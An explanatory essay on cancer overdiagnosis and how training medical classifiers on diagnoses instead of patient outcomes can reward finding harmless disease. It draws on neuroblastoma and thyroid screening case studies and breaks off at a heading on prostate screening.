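# Overdiagnosis and the training of superhuman classifiers on delayed outcomes

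## What overdiagnosis is, and why the choice of label matters

Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a disease that would never have caused symptoms or death in the person's lifetime. The term comes mainly from cancer screening, the testing of people who have no symptoms. A pathologist correctly finds that cells from such a person meet the accepted criteria for cancer, but without the test the person would have lived just as long and never known about it. *Overdiagnosis in Cancer* (Welch and Black, 2010) reviews evidence of this in cancers of the breast, prostate, lung, thyroid, kidney and skin, and in neuroblastoma, a rare childhood tumour. *Screening and overdiagnosis* (2015) notes that it can also happen with hypertension, diabetes or osteoporosis.

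Many medical classifiers are trained on diagnoses, so overdiagnosis affects their training. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as mammograms, into categories. If the category is "cancer" and some of the cancers in the training set were harmless, training rewards the program for finding harmless and dangerous cancers alike. A radiologist who reads the same mammogram can dispute an ordinary classifier's verdict, but experts cannot confirm or refute a superhuman classifier's verdicts from the same input. Testing those verdicts requires waiting for the patient's outcome, which may take decades to emerge and which treatment may alter.

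### Real disease without harm

A medical dictionary once defined cancer as "a neoplastic disease the natural course of which is fatal". Welch and Black, who quote the definition, consider it largely accurate for an era when patients came to the doctor with symptoms. Then scans and blood tests began to find tumours long before any symptoms appeared. Some of these tumours grew fast, some grew slowly, some stopped growing and a few shrank. The pathologist's label "cancer" describes tissue at a single moment and is a poor predictor of how the tumour will behave.

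A tumour can prove harmless in two ways. It may never progress, for instance because it outgrows its blood supply or because the immune system contains it. Or it may progress so slowly that the person dies of something else before symptoms appear. This can happen even with a fast-growing cancer, if a test catches it when it is very small or when the patient has little time left. *Overdetection of Breast Cancer* summarises work by Ryser and colleagues, who estimated the rate of overdiagnosis at 15% among American women aged 50 to 74 who had a mammogram every two years. They estimated that a third of the overdiagnosed cancers were indolent, and that the other two thirds were progressing but the woman would have died of another cause first.

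Whether a tumour is harmless therefore depends on the person who has it. According to *Screening and overdiagnosis*, the word "overdiagnosis" first meant the diagnosis of a disease whose pathology showed it to be inconsequential, whoever the patient was. Under the present definition, the same small prostate tumour may be harmless in a man of 85 and consequential in a man of 55, meaning that it would cause him symptoms or death if left undetected.

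Autopsies indicate roughly how much harmless disease there is to find. In one study that Welch and Black review, Harach and colleagues cut the thyroid glands from 101 Finnish autopsies into slices 2.5 mm apart and found papillary carcinoma, a common thyroid cancer, in 36% of them. Many of the tumours were narrower than the slices, and the investigators thought that with thin enough slices they would find one in nearly everybody. The lifetime risk of death or metastatic disease from thyroid cancer is about 0.1%. Welch and Black estimate that 30 to 70% of men over 60 have detectable prostate cancer, while the lifetime risk of death or metastatic disease from it is 4%. For breast cancer, they estimate that 7 to 39% of women aged 40 to 70 have detectable disease, and the lifetime risk is also 4%. The ranges are wide partly because pathologists define cancer differently and partly because some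 investigators searched more thoroughly than others. Investigators took fewer than ten slices per breast in one series and more than 200 in another.

### False positives, overtreatment and lead time

A false positive is a positive result when the disease is absent. *Cancer overdiagnosis* (Srivastava, Koay and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a patient whose stool test is positive but whose colonoscopy shows no cancer or polyps. Welch and Black call the impact of a false positive largely transitory, since further testing usually exposes it. Overdiagnosis is not exposed this way, because the biopsy confirms the disease. A screening programme can therefore reduce its false positives while overdiagnosing as many people as before, or more. Readers may confuse false positives with overdiagnosis because *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025)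 uses "over-detection" for findings that prove benign, while other authors use nearly the same word as a synonym for overdiagnosis.

Overdiagnosis often leads to overtreatment. *Do health professionals know about overdiagnosis in screening* explains that at the time of an early diagnosis, nobody can tell a harmless case from one that would later have caused symptoms, so doctors manage them all in the same way. Patients with harmless cases then get surgery, radiation or drugs that cannot benefit them. Doctors can monitor the tumour instead, which spares the patient some of this, but the patient still faces anxiety and repeated tests, and sometimes the diagnosis affects their insurance.

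Lead time is how much earlier a test leads to a diagnosis that would have come anyway. According to The Cancer Letter's *Estimating overdiagnosis is hard* (2019), a person is overdiagnosed when the lead time exceeds their remaining life. A shorter lead time does no harm by itself, but it distorts survival figures. Imagine a woman who will die of breast cancer at 70 whatever anyone does. If symptoms lead to her diagnosis at 67, she survives three years, and if a mammogram leads to it at 64, she survives six. The earlier diagnosis makes her count as a five-year survivor without extending her life. Berry (2008) notes in *The screening mammography paradox* that subtracting the lead time from each patient's survival would correct for this if we knew how long it was.

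### Why the cases can be counted but not named

We can be certain that a patient was overdiagnosed only if the patient is never treated, never develops symptoms, and dies of another cause. Few diagnosed patients fit this description, because most accept treatment. If a woman is well fifteen years after surgery for a small tumour found by a mammogram, the mammogram may have saved her life, or it may have led to an operation she did not need. Her medical record will look the same either way. According to Welch and Black, the more overdiagnosis a screening programme causes, the more people believe that it saved them, and the more popular it becomes.

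Investigators can estimate overdiagnosis in groups by comparing a screened population with a similar unscreened one and looking for excess incidence, a surplus of diagnoses in the screened group that persists after the other group has had time to catch up. Cancer Research UK's *Overdiagnosis* gives a figure of about three women overdiagnosed for each life that breast screening saves. Orlandi, Rolli and Pastorino (2025), in *Overdiagnosis in Lung Cancer Screening*, note that researchers can likewise estimate a population rate for lung cancer but have no diagnostic criteria for identifying individual cases of overdiagnosis. This is a problem for anyone assembling training data, because a population rate does not provide a label for each patient.

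### Length bias

Screening also finds a disproportionate share of slow-growing tumours. Every tumour has a sojourn time, the period when a test could detect it but the patient has no symptoms. Aggressive tumours have shorter sojourn times than slow-growing ones. Since a test can catch only the tumours that are in this period on the day, it finds them in proportion to their sojourn times. This is called length bias. Berry compares it to looking up at the night sky, where a shooting star you happen to see is likely to have a long arc.

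The size of the effect follows from a relation that *A note on the catch-up time method* describes as long known. In a steady state, the number of people with detectable but silent disease is roughly the number of new cases per year multiplied by the mean sojourn time. Suppose a fast tumour and a slow tumour each arise in 100 people a year, and the fast one stays detectable but silent for one year and the slow one for ten. A perfect test, given once to everybody, would find about 100 fast tumours and 1,000 slow ones, although the two arise equally often.

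Repeating the test reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. With a mammogram every two years, a tumour that is detectable for six months has a one in four chance of coinciding with a screen, whereas one that is detectable for two years or more is almost certain to. The fast-growing tumours that screening misses appear as interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Srivastava and colleagues report that in breast screening these are usually more aggressive than the cancers that mammography finds. Some tumours have a sojourn time longer than the patient's remaining life. Detecting one of these is overdiagnosis, which *An ongoing case-control study to evaluate the NHS breast screening programme* calls the "extreme form of length bias".

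Epidemiologists worked out length bias to correct survival statistics, but we can readily infer its consequence for machine learning. Slow-growing cancers make up a larger share of a hospital's archive of screen-detected cancers than of all the cancers the population develops, and a classifier trained on that archive will have seen mostly slow-growing disease labeled "cancer".

### Labels and the usual measures of success

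To train a classifier, developers collect many inputs and give each one a label, which is the answer the program should give. The program produces a score for each input, and the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. A threshold then turns each score into a verdict. Training takes the patient's welfare into account only if the labels reflect it.

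For a mammogram, the label can come from radiologists, who grade each image by how suspicious it looks, or from the pathology report. *Development and validation of a deep learning model* (2022) describes the trade-off. Radiologists' grades are plentiful but subjective, and a model trained on them may flag images that look suspicious but are not cancer. Pathology results avoid that mistake. They are outcome labels, which record what later happened, such as a biopsy result, a diagnosis or a death. But a biopsy result shows only whether the tissue meets the definition of cancer, and pathologists don't always agree on that. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 skin lesions that doctors had suspected of being melanoma, and all eight agreed on only 424. They disagreed most about the early melanomas.

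The dermatologist Adewole Adamson and H. Gilbert Welch raised this problem in a 2019 commentary in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They argued, as Healthcare IT News reported, that there is no single right answer to what constitutes cancer, because doctors care about how a disease develops over time and the pathologist sees it at only one moment. A program trained on the labels "cancer" and "not cancer" has the same limitation. As a partial remedy, they proposed training programs to recognise an intermediate category for lesions on which pathologists disagree. This would help to the extent that those lesions are more likely to be harmless, but it would not help with a tumour that every pathologist calls cancer and that would never have harmed the patient.

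Three measures describe how well a classifier's outputs match its labels. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value, here just predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) cites a pooled sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 93% for programs that look for early pancreatic cancer in scans. Among 100,000 people of whom 100 had the disease, such a program would find 88 of them and wrongly flag about 7,000 others, for a predictive value of little more than 1%. All three measures are calculated from the labels, so if "has the disease" includes harmless disease, finding harmless disease improves the score.

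### Proxy optimization

Proxy optimization means improving a measurable stand-in for a goal, whether or not the goal improves with it. The usual warning about it is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. It does not discuss screening, so the screening examples here are not from the paper. In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting the cases with the highest proxy also selects cases with large errors in their favour. In screening, harmless disease is the error. In the extremal kind, selection reaches a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when a scanner shows lesions far smaller than those on which doctors based their prognoses. In the causal kind, somebody acts on the proxy and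 the action changes the relation. For example, a builder places many windmills according to a map of wind speeds, and the windmills alter the wind. Treatment changes outcomes in the same way. In the adversarial kind, another agent with its own aims exploits the measure. A vendor who knows that hospitals compare products by sensitivity has a reason to tune for small, slow tumours.

### When a ranking by disease is a ranking by danger

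How much damage does the wrong label do? The answer takes a little probability. Let x be the input, for example a scan together with the patient's age. Let Y mean that the person now has a condition that meets the definition of the disease, and let H mean that this condition would cause harm, in the form of symptoms or death, if left undetected. By construction H implies Y: nobody can come to harm from a disease they do not have. The event "H" is then the same as the event "H and Y", and the rule for the probability of two events together gives

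P(H|x) = P(Y|x) × P(H|Y,x).

Given the input x, the chance of dangerous disease, P(H|x), is the chance of disease, P(Y|x), multiplied by the chance that the disease, if present, is dangerous. Doctors and patients want to know P(H|x), but a classifier trained on diagnoses estimates P(Y|x), and its training data don't record which of the diagnosed diseases were dangerous.

If P(H|Y,x) were the same for everybody, the scores would overstate the danger by a constant factor but still rank patients correctly. The ranking would also be correct if P(H|Y,x) rose with P(Y|x), or fell only gently. Two patients are ranked in the wrong order when the one with the higher P(Y|x) has the lower P(H|Y,x), and the ratio between their P(H|Y,x) values is larger than the ratio between their P(Y|x) values. For example, a patient with a 90% chance of disease, of which a tenth is dangerous, has a 9% chance of dangerous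 disease. A second patient with a 40% chance of disease, of which half is dangerous, has a 20% chance. The second patient's disease is five times as likely to be dangerous, which outweighs the first patient's 2.25 times higher chance of disease. A classifier trained on diagnoses, however accurate, still ranks the first patient higher.

Statisticians have studied the same question as a problem of corrupted labels. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, suppose that each true label flips with a probability that may depend on the input, and ask when a model fitted to the flipped labels still ranks the inputs correctly. Their formula carries over to screening if H is the true label and Y the corrupted one. No consequential disease loses its label, since H implies Y, so errors run in one direction only. Write r(x) for the chance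 that a person with input x who has no consequential disease has harmless disease. Then

P(Y|x) = P(H|x) + r(x) × (1 − P(H|x)).

As long as r(x) stays below 1, the right-hand side grows when either P(H|x) or r(x) grows. The ranking is therefore preserved if people in greater danger are at least as prone to harmless disease as people in less danger. Menon and colleagues prove order preservation under related conditions, and show that it is not guaranteed without some such link between the label flips and the truth. Their favourable case resembles human error, where annotators make the most mistakes on the hardest examples. There is no reason to expect harmless disease to follow that pattern, and it may be concentrated in a particular type of lesion or at a particular age.

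Age plausibly moves P(Y|x) and P(H|Y,x) in opposite directions. The reservoir of prostate cancer grows as men get older, which raises P(Y|x), but older men also have less time left in which a tumour could do harm, which lowers P(H|Y,x). Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between cancers, since the dangerous forms also become more common with age. Something similar may hold for image features. If some texture occurs mainly in slow tumours, a classifier trained on diagnoses should treat it as a sign of disease, even though a doctor worried about death should find it mildly reassuring.

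Adding more features to a model does not necessarily correct for a flawed label. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, compare a model that uses every available feature with one that leaves a feature out, when both train on a proxy. Suppose that, among people who are alike in the remaining features, the fuller model's predictions have a zero or negative correlation with the true outcome. Then the simpler model predicts the true outcome at least as well, measured by mean squared error, even though the fuller model predicts the proxy better. In an example using synthetic data modelled on real patient records, two models predicted future medical costs as a proxy for medical need, one from 150 variables and the other from 128, without past costs and demographics. The smaller model identified more of the patients who went on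 to have at least three chronic diseases, however many places the care programme had. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that extra information helps as usual if the proxy differs from the truth only by independent noise. Length bias gives reason to doubt that harmless disease behaves like independent noise, because the slow growth that makes a tumour harmless also makes it easier to find.

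### Two models, one of them apparently better

The label can mislead through the ranking, and the usual measures can mislead as well. In an invented example, 400 of 100,000 people have a consequential lesion and 400 others have a harmless one. Model A finds 300 of the consequential lesions and 100 of the harmless ones. Model B also finds 300 consequential lesions, but it finds 250 harmless ones. Each model also flags 1,000 people who have no disease.

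| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential lesions found, of 400 | 300 | 300 |
| Harmless lesions found, of 400 | 100 | 250 |
| False positives | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity, any disease | 50% | 69% |
| Predictive value, any disease | 29% | 35% |
| Sensitivity, consequential disease | 75% | 75% |
| Predictive value, consequential disease | 21% | 19% |

B finds no more dangerous disease than A, and it overdiagnoses 250 people where A overdiagnoses 100, as the last two rows of the table show. But a buyer who scored both against the diagnosis would choose B, because it has higher sensitivity (550 of 800 lesions against 400 of 800), higher predictive value (550 of 1,550 alarms against 400 of 1,400) and the same specificity. Nobody could fill in the last two rows on the day of the test, because that requires knowing which lesions were harmless.

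A model can also improve without changing these measures. A model C that found 350 consequential and 50 harmless lesions, and had the same 1,000 false positives, would match A on sensitivity, specificity and predictive value for any disease. But it would find 50 more consequential lesions than A and overdiagnose half as many people.

Real comparisons sometimes resemble that of A and B on a small scale. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026) compared a program that reads prostate biopsies with the consensus of 11 pathologists. The program identified all 109 malignant slides and the pathologists identified 107. On 41 benign slides, the program raised three false alarms and the pathologists raised two. The two malignant slides that the pathologists missed held small foci of Gleason pattern 3, a low grade of prostate cancer. Tumours made up only of that pattern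 have a Gleason score of 6, and Srivastava and colleagues describe them as having a low capacity to spread or cause death. The program's whole gain in sensitivity therefore came from the kind of disease most likely to be harmless, though two slides are far too few to judge the program by, and a small low-grade focus can lie near a more dangerous cancer. Cirillo (2024), in *Deceptive Measures of “Success” in Early Cancer Detection*, concludes that screening tests should be shown to prevent deaths before they are credited with finding cancers.

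### Three difficulties

Three problems make it hard to train on H instead of Y, which would be the obvious fix. They arise whether the classifier reads mammograms, hospital records or a language model's answers. One is that the available label is the wrong target. It records something that usually accompanies harm, so fitting it better may not improve detection of harm.

Delay is another problem. Overdiagnosis usually comes to light in randomised trials that take years or decades, as *Quantifying machine learning-induced overdiagnosis in sepsis* (2021) observes, and by then the patients have already suffered the consequences. Researchers can shorten the wait with a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, but they risk choosing a wrong target again.

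The last is confounding by intervention, where treating the patient changes the outcome used to judge the prediction. Suppose a classifier flags a tumour, a surgeon removes it, and the patient dies at 90 of a stroke. If the tumour was dangerous, the alarm was correct and the operation worked, but if it was harmless, the alarm led to a needless operation. The outcome label is "no cancer death" in both cases, so the scan would be treated as evidence of safety when a model is trained on that label.

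## Neuroblastoma and thyroid cancer: correct diagnoses that saved few or no lives

Neuroblastoma is a childhood cancer of nerve tissue, and in the 1970s it looked like a good candidate for screening. *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines* (Woods, 2021) reports that about 90% of children diagnosed because of symptoms have raised levels of certain chemicals in their urine. Doctors cure about 90% of children diagnosed before 18 months of age. Only about 55% of those diagnosed between the ages of one and four survive for five years, according to Testing Treatments' *Lessons from neuroblastoma screening*. A cheap test on a wet nappy could find the tumours in infancy, which might save many lives. But doctors knew that some neuroblastomas disappear without treatment.

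### Urine tests for infants in Japan

Kyoto began testing infants' urine for signs of neuroblastoma in 1973, and Japan extended the programme to the whole country in the mid-1980s. Parents collected the samples at home and posted them to a laboratory. Between April 1987 and March 2000 the programme tested 14.5 million infants and found neuroblastoma in 2,084 of them, according to *MYCN gene amplification is a powerful prognostic factor even in infantile neuroblastoma*.

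*Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) reports that survival among patients in Kyoto rose from 17.1% to 72.2% after testing began. In the first three years of the national programme, doctors diagnosed 337 infants through screening, and 97% of them were alive in 1990.

Both figures measure survival among diagnosed children, which rises when harmless disease is diagnosed. If ten children a year develop symptoms of neuroblastoma and five of them die, survival is 50%. If a urine test then adds 20 infants whose tumours would have disappeared, survival rises to 83%, although five children still die. Lead time inflates survival further. Testing Treatments reports that an Australian specialist re-analysed the Japanese results, counting survival from birth instead of from diagnosis, and found no difference between screened and unscreened children. New South Wales dropped the screening programme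 it had been planning.

### The controlled studies in Quebec and Germany

Researchers in Quebec and Germany compared screened children with children born in the same years in places that had no screening. Neither study was randomised. Woods explains that Quebec expected to need heavy advertising to persuade parents, and that a randomised trial there would have had trouble keeping the screened and unscreened groups apart. *A population-based study of the usefulness of screening for neuroblastoma* (Woods, Tuchman and colleagues, 1996) reported how many cancers the Quebec programme had found. The Quebec death rates appeared in 2002, in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine* as *Neuroblastoma screening at one year of age* (Schilling, Spix and colleagues, 2002), which reported the German results.

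| | Quebec | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Children offered the test | 476,603 | 2,581,188 |
| Age at the test | 3 weeks and 6 months | About 1 year |
| Participation | 91% at 3 weeks, 74% at 6 months | 61% |
| Comparison group | Ontario, Minnesota and other areas | 2,117,600 children in ten other states |
| Cancers found by screening | 43 | 149 |
| Cancers diagnosed after a negative test | 52 | 55 |
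| Neuroblastoma deaths per 100,000, screened group | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Neuroblastoma deaths per 100,000, comparison group | 3.3 to 5.3 | 1.2 |

The death rates in the two columns cover different lengths of follow-up, so they cannot be set against each other.

Doctors in Quebec diagnosed 118 cases, where American rates predicted 54.5. The same method predicted 123 cases in Ontario and Minnesota together, exactly the number diagnosed there, so the prediction for Quebec was probably sound. Nearly all of Quebec's surplus was in infants. If screening had caught dangerous tumours early, fewer older children than expected should have been diagnosed with advanced disease, but Quebec had 22 such cases against an expected 14.4, a difference that chance could explain. Screening found 43 cases, fewer than the surplus of about 64, so doctors must also have diagnosed more cases than expected without the test.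 The surplus is therefore not a count of overdiagnosed infants.

The German figures allow a better estimate of overdiagnosis. Screening found about 10 cases per 100,000 children tested, and Schilling and colleagues estimated that 7 of those 10 were overdiagnosed (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 9.2). That is roughly 70% of the cancers that screening found, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from under half to about 90%. Stage 4 disease, which has spread to distant parts of the body, was about equally common in screened and unscreened children, at 3.7 and 3.8 per 100,000.

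The German study also shows that survival rates can mislead. When Schilling and colleagues reported, 146 of the 149 children whose cancer was found by screening were alive (98%), compared with 41 of the 55 whose cancer appeared after a negative test (75%). The death rate was no lower in the screened population than in the unscreened one, so a hospital that compared only these two groups of patients would wrongly conclude that the test saved lives.

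Deaths from neuroblastoma are rare, so both studies could have missed a small benefit. The US National Cancer Institute's *Neuroblastoma Screening (PDQ®)* puts the death rate in Quebec at 1.11 times that of Ontario, with a confidence interval from 0.64 to 1.92, which is consistent with a reduction of a third. Longer follow-up in Germany makes a large benefit less likely. In *Neuroblastoma Screening at 1 Year of Age*, Berthold, Spix and colleagues (2021) counted diagnoses up to age six and found 15.7 per 100,000 births among participants and 9.3 in the comparison states. If screening had only brought diagnoses forward, the unscreened children would have caught up by then. There were 3.5 deaths per 100,000 births in the screening states and 3.8 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

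Neuroblastoma screening failed because of which tumours the test could detect, not because of false positives. About half of the infants who tested positive in Quebec had neuroblastoma, compared with only about one in twelve in Germany, but both programmes overdiagnosed and neither reduced deaths. Woods and colleagues re-examined stored urine from the 52 Quebec children whose cancer appeared after a negative test, and in 49 of them the marker levels had been too low to detect. According to Woods, the tumours that screening missed were much more likely to have dangerous features, such as extra copies of the MYCN gene, while the great majority of those it found would have regressed or responded to mild treatment.

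### Japan stops screening

In May 2003 Japan's health ministry convened a committee to reconsider the programme in light of the two studies. Three months later the committee recommended halting it, and most municipalities stopped testing within a year.

Some Japanese researchers think this was a mistake. *Effectiveness of Nationwide Screening Program for Neuroblastoma in Japan* (Hisashige, 2014) compared 3.7 million screened children with 600,000 from the same prefectures whose parents had not taken part. The screened children's death rate from neuroblastoma was 45% lower, and their rate of advanced disease between the ages of one and four was 60% lower. Hisashige objects that Quebec used an older and less accurate urine test, and that Germany's comparison states were mainly in the former East, where doctors may have identified and treated the disease differently.

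The objection about the test does not apply to Germany, which used the newer method. The objection about East and West is more serious, but Berthold and colleagues also compared the screened children with children born before and after the study and found no difference in mortality. Hisashige's own comparison is weaker than the Quebec and German studies in one respect, because families who decline a free test may differ from those who accept it. Katanoda describes an earlier Japanese study that found 72% lower mortality among participants. Its investigators wanted to check whether non-participants also died more often of other causes, which would have suggested that the families differed, but the ministry refused to give them the death certificates.

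Stopping the programme provided another test. If screening cut a child's risk by 45%, and 86% of children took part, then ending it should have raised deaths by about 60%. The National Cancer Institute describes a nationwide study in which death rates stayed very similar from 1993 to 2014. *Effects of the Cessation of Mass Screening for Neuroblastoma at 6 Months* (Ioka, Inoue and colleagues, 2016) found that diagnoses in infants in Osaka rose from 27.7 per million in the late 1970s to 220.6 in the early 1990s, and fell back to 27.5 after screening stopped. The death rate among children under 15 was 2.7 per million both in the last years of screening and in the years that followed. Treatment was improving over the same period, which could have hidden part of a rise, but hiding all of it would have taken a remarkable coincidence.

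### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea's national cancer screening programme, launched in 1999, did not cover the thyroid, but clinics offered cheap ultrasound scans of the neck as an add-on to other tests. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in 2014 that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis in 2011 was 15 times that of 1993, while mortality remained stable. The rate had reached 62.5 per 100,000 by 2012, according to *Long-term survival of patients with thyroid cancer*. *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer* gives a death rate of about 0.5 per 100,000, unchanged over ten years. At those rates, Korean doctors were diagnosing more than a hundred people for every one who died of the disease.

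Most of the new cancers were small. In a sample of 5,796 patients' records studied by Park and colleagues, tumours under 20 mm made up 94.4% of the increase between 1999 and 2008, according to MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature, Guidelines, and FDA Actions*. Many patients had surgery. *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014) quotes an analysis of insurance claims for more than 15,000 Koreans who had thyroid operations, of whom 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that disturbs the body's calcium levels, and 2% had a paralysed vocal cord. Most patients also need replacement thyroid hormone for life.

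From early 2014, critics argued publicly that doctors should discourage ultrasound screening. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* reports that diagnoses peaked in 2012, fell sharply between 2013 and 2015, and then held steady until 2018. A true epidemic would be unlikely to end so quickly. But the same study found that mortality from thyroid cancer was lowest in 2013 and rose significantly until 2018, and it raises the possibility that doctors had begun to overlook high-risk patients. If deaths are counted per diagnosed patient, some of the rise could come from having fewer harmless cases in the denominator, but that would not explain a rise in deaths per head of population.

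The doubt is hard to settle because Korea had no comparison group. In Germany, screened and unscreened children were born in the same years and doctors could offer them the same drugs, so a difference in deaths between them would have pointed to screening. Korea's death rate combined the effects of screening with those of any other changes over the same period. Mortality would have stayed stable if the extra cancers were harmless, but also if dangerous cancers were becoming more common and earlier treatment prevented the additional deaths. As some evidence of a real increase, the American Thyroid Association's *Clinical Thyroidology for the Public* notes that cancers found without screening rose by 18.7% over the period that Park and colleagues studied. National statistics are also poorly suited to detecting a modest benefit or harm when there are so few deaths to begin with.

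Overdiagnosis is still the best explanation for most of the surge. Total incidence rose more than sixfold over the same nine years, far more than 18.7%, and the Finnish autopsies had already shown that small, undetected thyroid cancers were common. The Korean figures can't show how many deaths screening prevented, if any. According to *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a 2026 review, no randomised trial has confirmed that thyroid screening works.

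### Learning the pathologist's verdict

Pathologists who called these tumours cancer were applying their definitions correctly, and developers train classifiers on their diagnoses. In a 2019 commentary, Adamson and Welch argue that these diagnoses are an unreliable standard for early cancers, since pathologists looking at the same slide often disagree. Adamson calls this "the lack of a histopathological gold standard" (quoted in Riboldi's 2020 *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*). They also argue that a slide shows the disease at only one moment and not how it will develop. They conclude that a program trained on such diagnoses will be more consistent than human pathologists but "won't necessarily be closer to the truth" (quoted in the Lown Institute's *How AI-powered cancer screening could impact overuse*). They add that if reading slides becomes fast and cheap, doctors may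 order more tests and so find more harmless disease.

The premise about disagreement and the premise about the future are independent, and they call for different remedies. If pathologists disagree because each makes random errors, training a program on labels from many of them averages the errors out, and the program may come closer to the consensus than any one pathologist does. AI could be a real improvement in that respect. But averaging does not help if the whole profession agrees on a label that does not predict harm. In the neuroblastoma studies, for example, the overdiagnosis did not depend on any dispute about what the tumours were, so the premise about the future is enough to support the conclusion.

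The "won't necessarily" in the conclusion allows for the favourable case described earlier, in which a ranking by disease is also a ranking by danger. Only patient outcomes can show whether that holds for a given cancer.

### A middle category built from disagreement

Adamson and Welch propose an intermediate category between "cancer" and "not cancer." A diverse panel of pathologists would read every training slide, and the program would learn three labels: all agree that it is cancer, all agree that it is not, or they disagree. Doctors could then examine the disputed lesions more closely and treat them more conservatively.

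An invented example shows how much this could achieve. Suppose a set of slides contains 100 harmless cancers and 100 consequential ones, and the panel disagrees on 40 of the harmless and 10 of the consequential. The middle category then holds 50 lesions, 80% of them harmless, so it makes sense to treat them less urgently. But those 50 include 10 consequential cancers, and 60 harmless ones remain in the category that everyone calls cancer.

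A larger panel also makes the middle category larger. If each pathologist independently departs from the usual reading on one slide in twenty, two pathologists will agree on about 90% of slides, but eight will all agree on only about 66%. In the melanoma study described earlier, requiring all eight experts to agree would have put 368 of the 792 lesions in the middle category. A category that large may accurately reflect uncertainty, but it gives doctors little guidance on whom to treat.

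To test whether lesions that pathologists disagree about are less dangerous, researchers have to follow patients with such lesions, preferably without treating them. This requires the long wait that the middle category was supposed to avoid.

### Why more hospitals cannot reveal a wrong target

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) found that most of the diagnostic models it reviewed learn to predict histological malignancy, meaning whether the tissue is cancer under the microscope. Developers trained ThyNet, one of the larger models, on 18,049 ultrasound images from 8,339 patients and tested it on patients from seven hospitals. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign nodule, was 0.922, against 0.839 for radiologists.

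In a simulation, ThyNet also cut the share of nodules sent for biopsy from 61.9% to 35.2%. This reduces false positives, because the patients spared a biopsy are those whose nodules look benign. It does not necessarily reduce overdiagnosis, because the program has learned to flag small harmless cancers along with the rest.

Li and Wang state that repeating a test against the same pathology endpoint cannot resolve the mismatch between cancer and harm. Two countries could have identical scans and pathology reports even if every thyroid cancer would eventually cause symptoms in one and nine out of ten never would in the other. A model would have the same sensitivity, specificity and AUC in both countries, because its scores and the pathology labels would be the same. Developers usually answer doubts about a model by testing it at more hospitals, but this would only make the estimates of those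 measures more precise, and they would still not distinguish the two countries.

External tests do catch other faults, such as a program performing worse at a hospital with different equipment. In one experiment that Li and Wang describe, a program for reading thyroid cells had an AUC of 0.978 on images from a slide scanner and 0.895 on smartphone photographs of the same 100 slides. But the urine test for neuroblastoma had, in effect, passed external validation, because it found real neuroblastomas in Japan, Quebec and Germany. Only comparing deaths and advanced disease showed that finding them did not help.

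The same mismatch affects models that predict whether thyroid cancer has spread to lymph nodes in the neck. Their labels come from surgically removed nodes, which often contain microscopic deposits that examinations before surgery did not show. The American Thyroid Association's 2025 guideline advises against removing nodes as a precaution in most patients with small, non-invasive tumours. A model that predicts microscopic deposits accurately could therefore lead surgeons to do operations that the guideline discourages. Li and Wang want such models judged by recurrence and surgical injuries instead.

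### Teaching a model from outcomes

One reply to Adamson and Welch is that developers need not train on the pathologist's verdict. According to the Lown Institute, Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies machine learning, urged developers at an event to "train the algorithm to replicate patient outcomes" instead of human judgment. The institute also reports that Australian researchers suggested the data could come from autopsies and from trials in which doctors watch tumours without treating them. A tumour found at the autopsy of someone who died of a stroke was probably harmless, and no treatment had altered its course.

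Tumours probably contain information about how they will develop. For example, infants whose neuroblastoma has extra copies of the MYCN gene tend to do badly, while the tumours that screening found almost never had them. Researchers discovered the gene's importance by relating tumours to outcomes, and a program with enough outcome data might discover similar signs.

The most useful thyroid data come from patients who choose active surveillance, meaning regular scans instead of immediate surgery. Li and Wang describe a study of 699 such patients at three Korean hospitals, 68 of whom progressed over a median of about three and a half years. Progression was more common in patients with diffuse thyroid disease or with blood vessels inside the tumour. However, 68 events are few for training an image model. Progression is also a surrogate endpoint, since a tumour can grow for years without causing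 harm. In addition, some patients have surgery because they want it, so no one learns how their tumours would have developed. Li and Wang found no validated AI system that predicts progression under surveillance. Models for other diseases have made more progress using later diagnoses or deaths as labels.

Better labels would not have made neuroblastoma screening effective. A model trained to predict later deaths from the infants' urine results could have learned that most raised levels were harmless, but it could not have identified the children in greatest danger, because most of the fatal tumours were undetectable in urine at the time of the test.

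## Prostate screening: a verdict that changed over 23 years

Longer follow-up has improved the case for prostate screening, though it did not change the verdict on neuroblastoma screening. The usual blood test for prostate cancer measures prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein made in the prostate. Benign enlargement and inflammation can also raise PSA levels, according to the University of Gothenburg's *PSA screening reduces prostate cancer mortality in long-term European study*. Doctors have long disputed whether PSA screening prevents enough deaths to justify the harmless cancers it finds. In the trial that NEJM Clinician describes as the most credible, the answer has depended heavily on how long the investigators followed participants.

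### How the European trial worked

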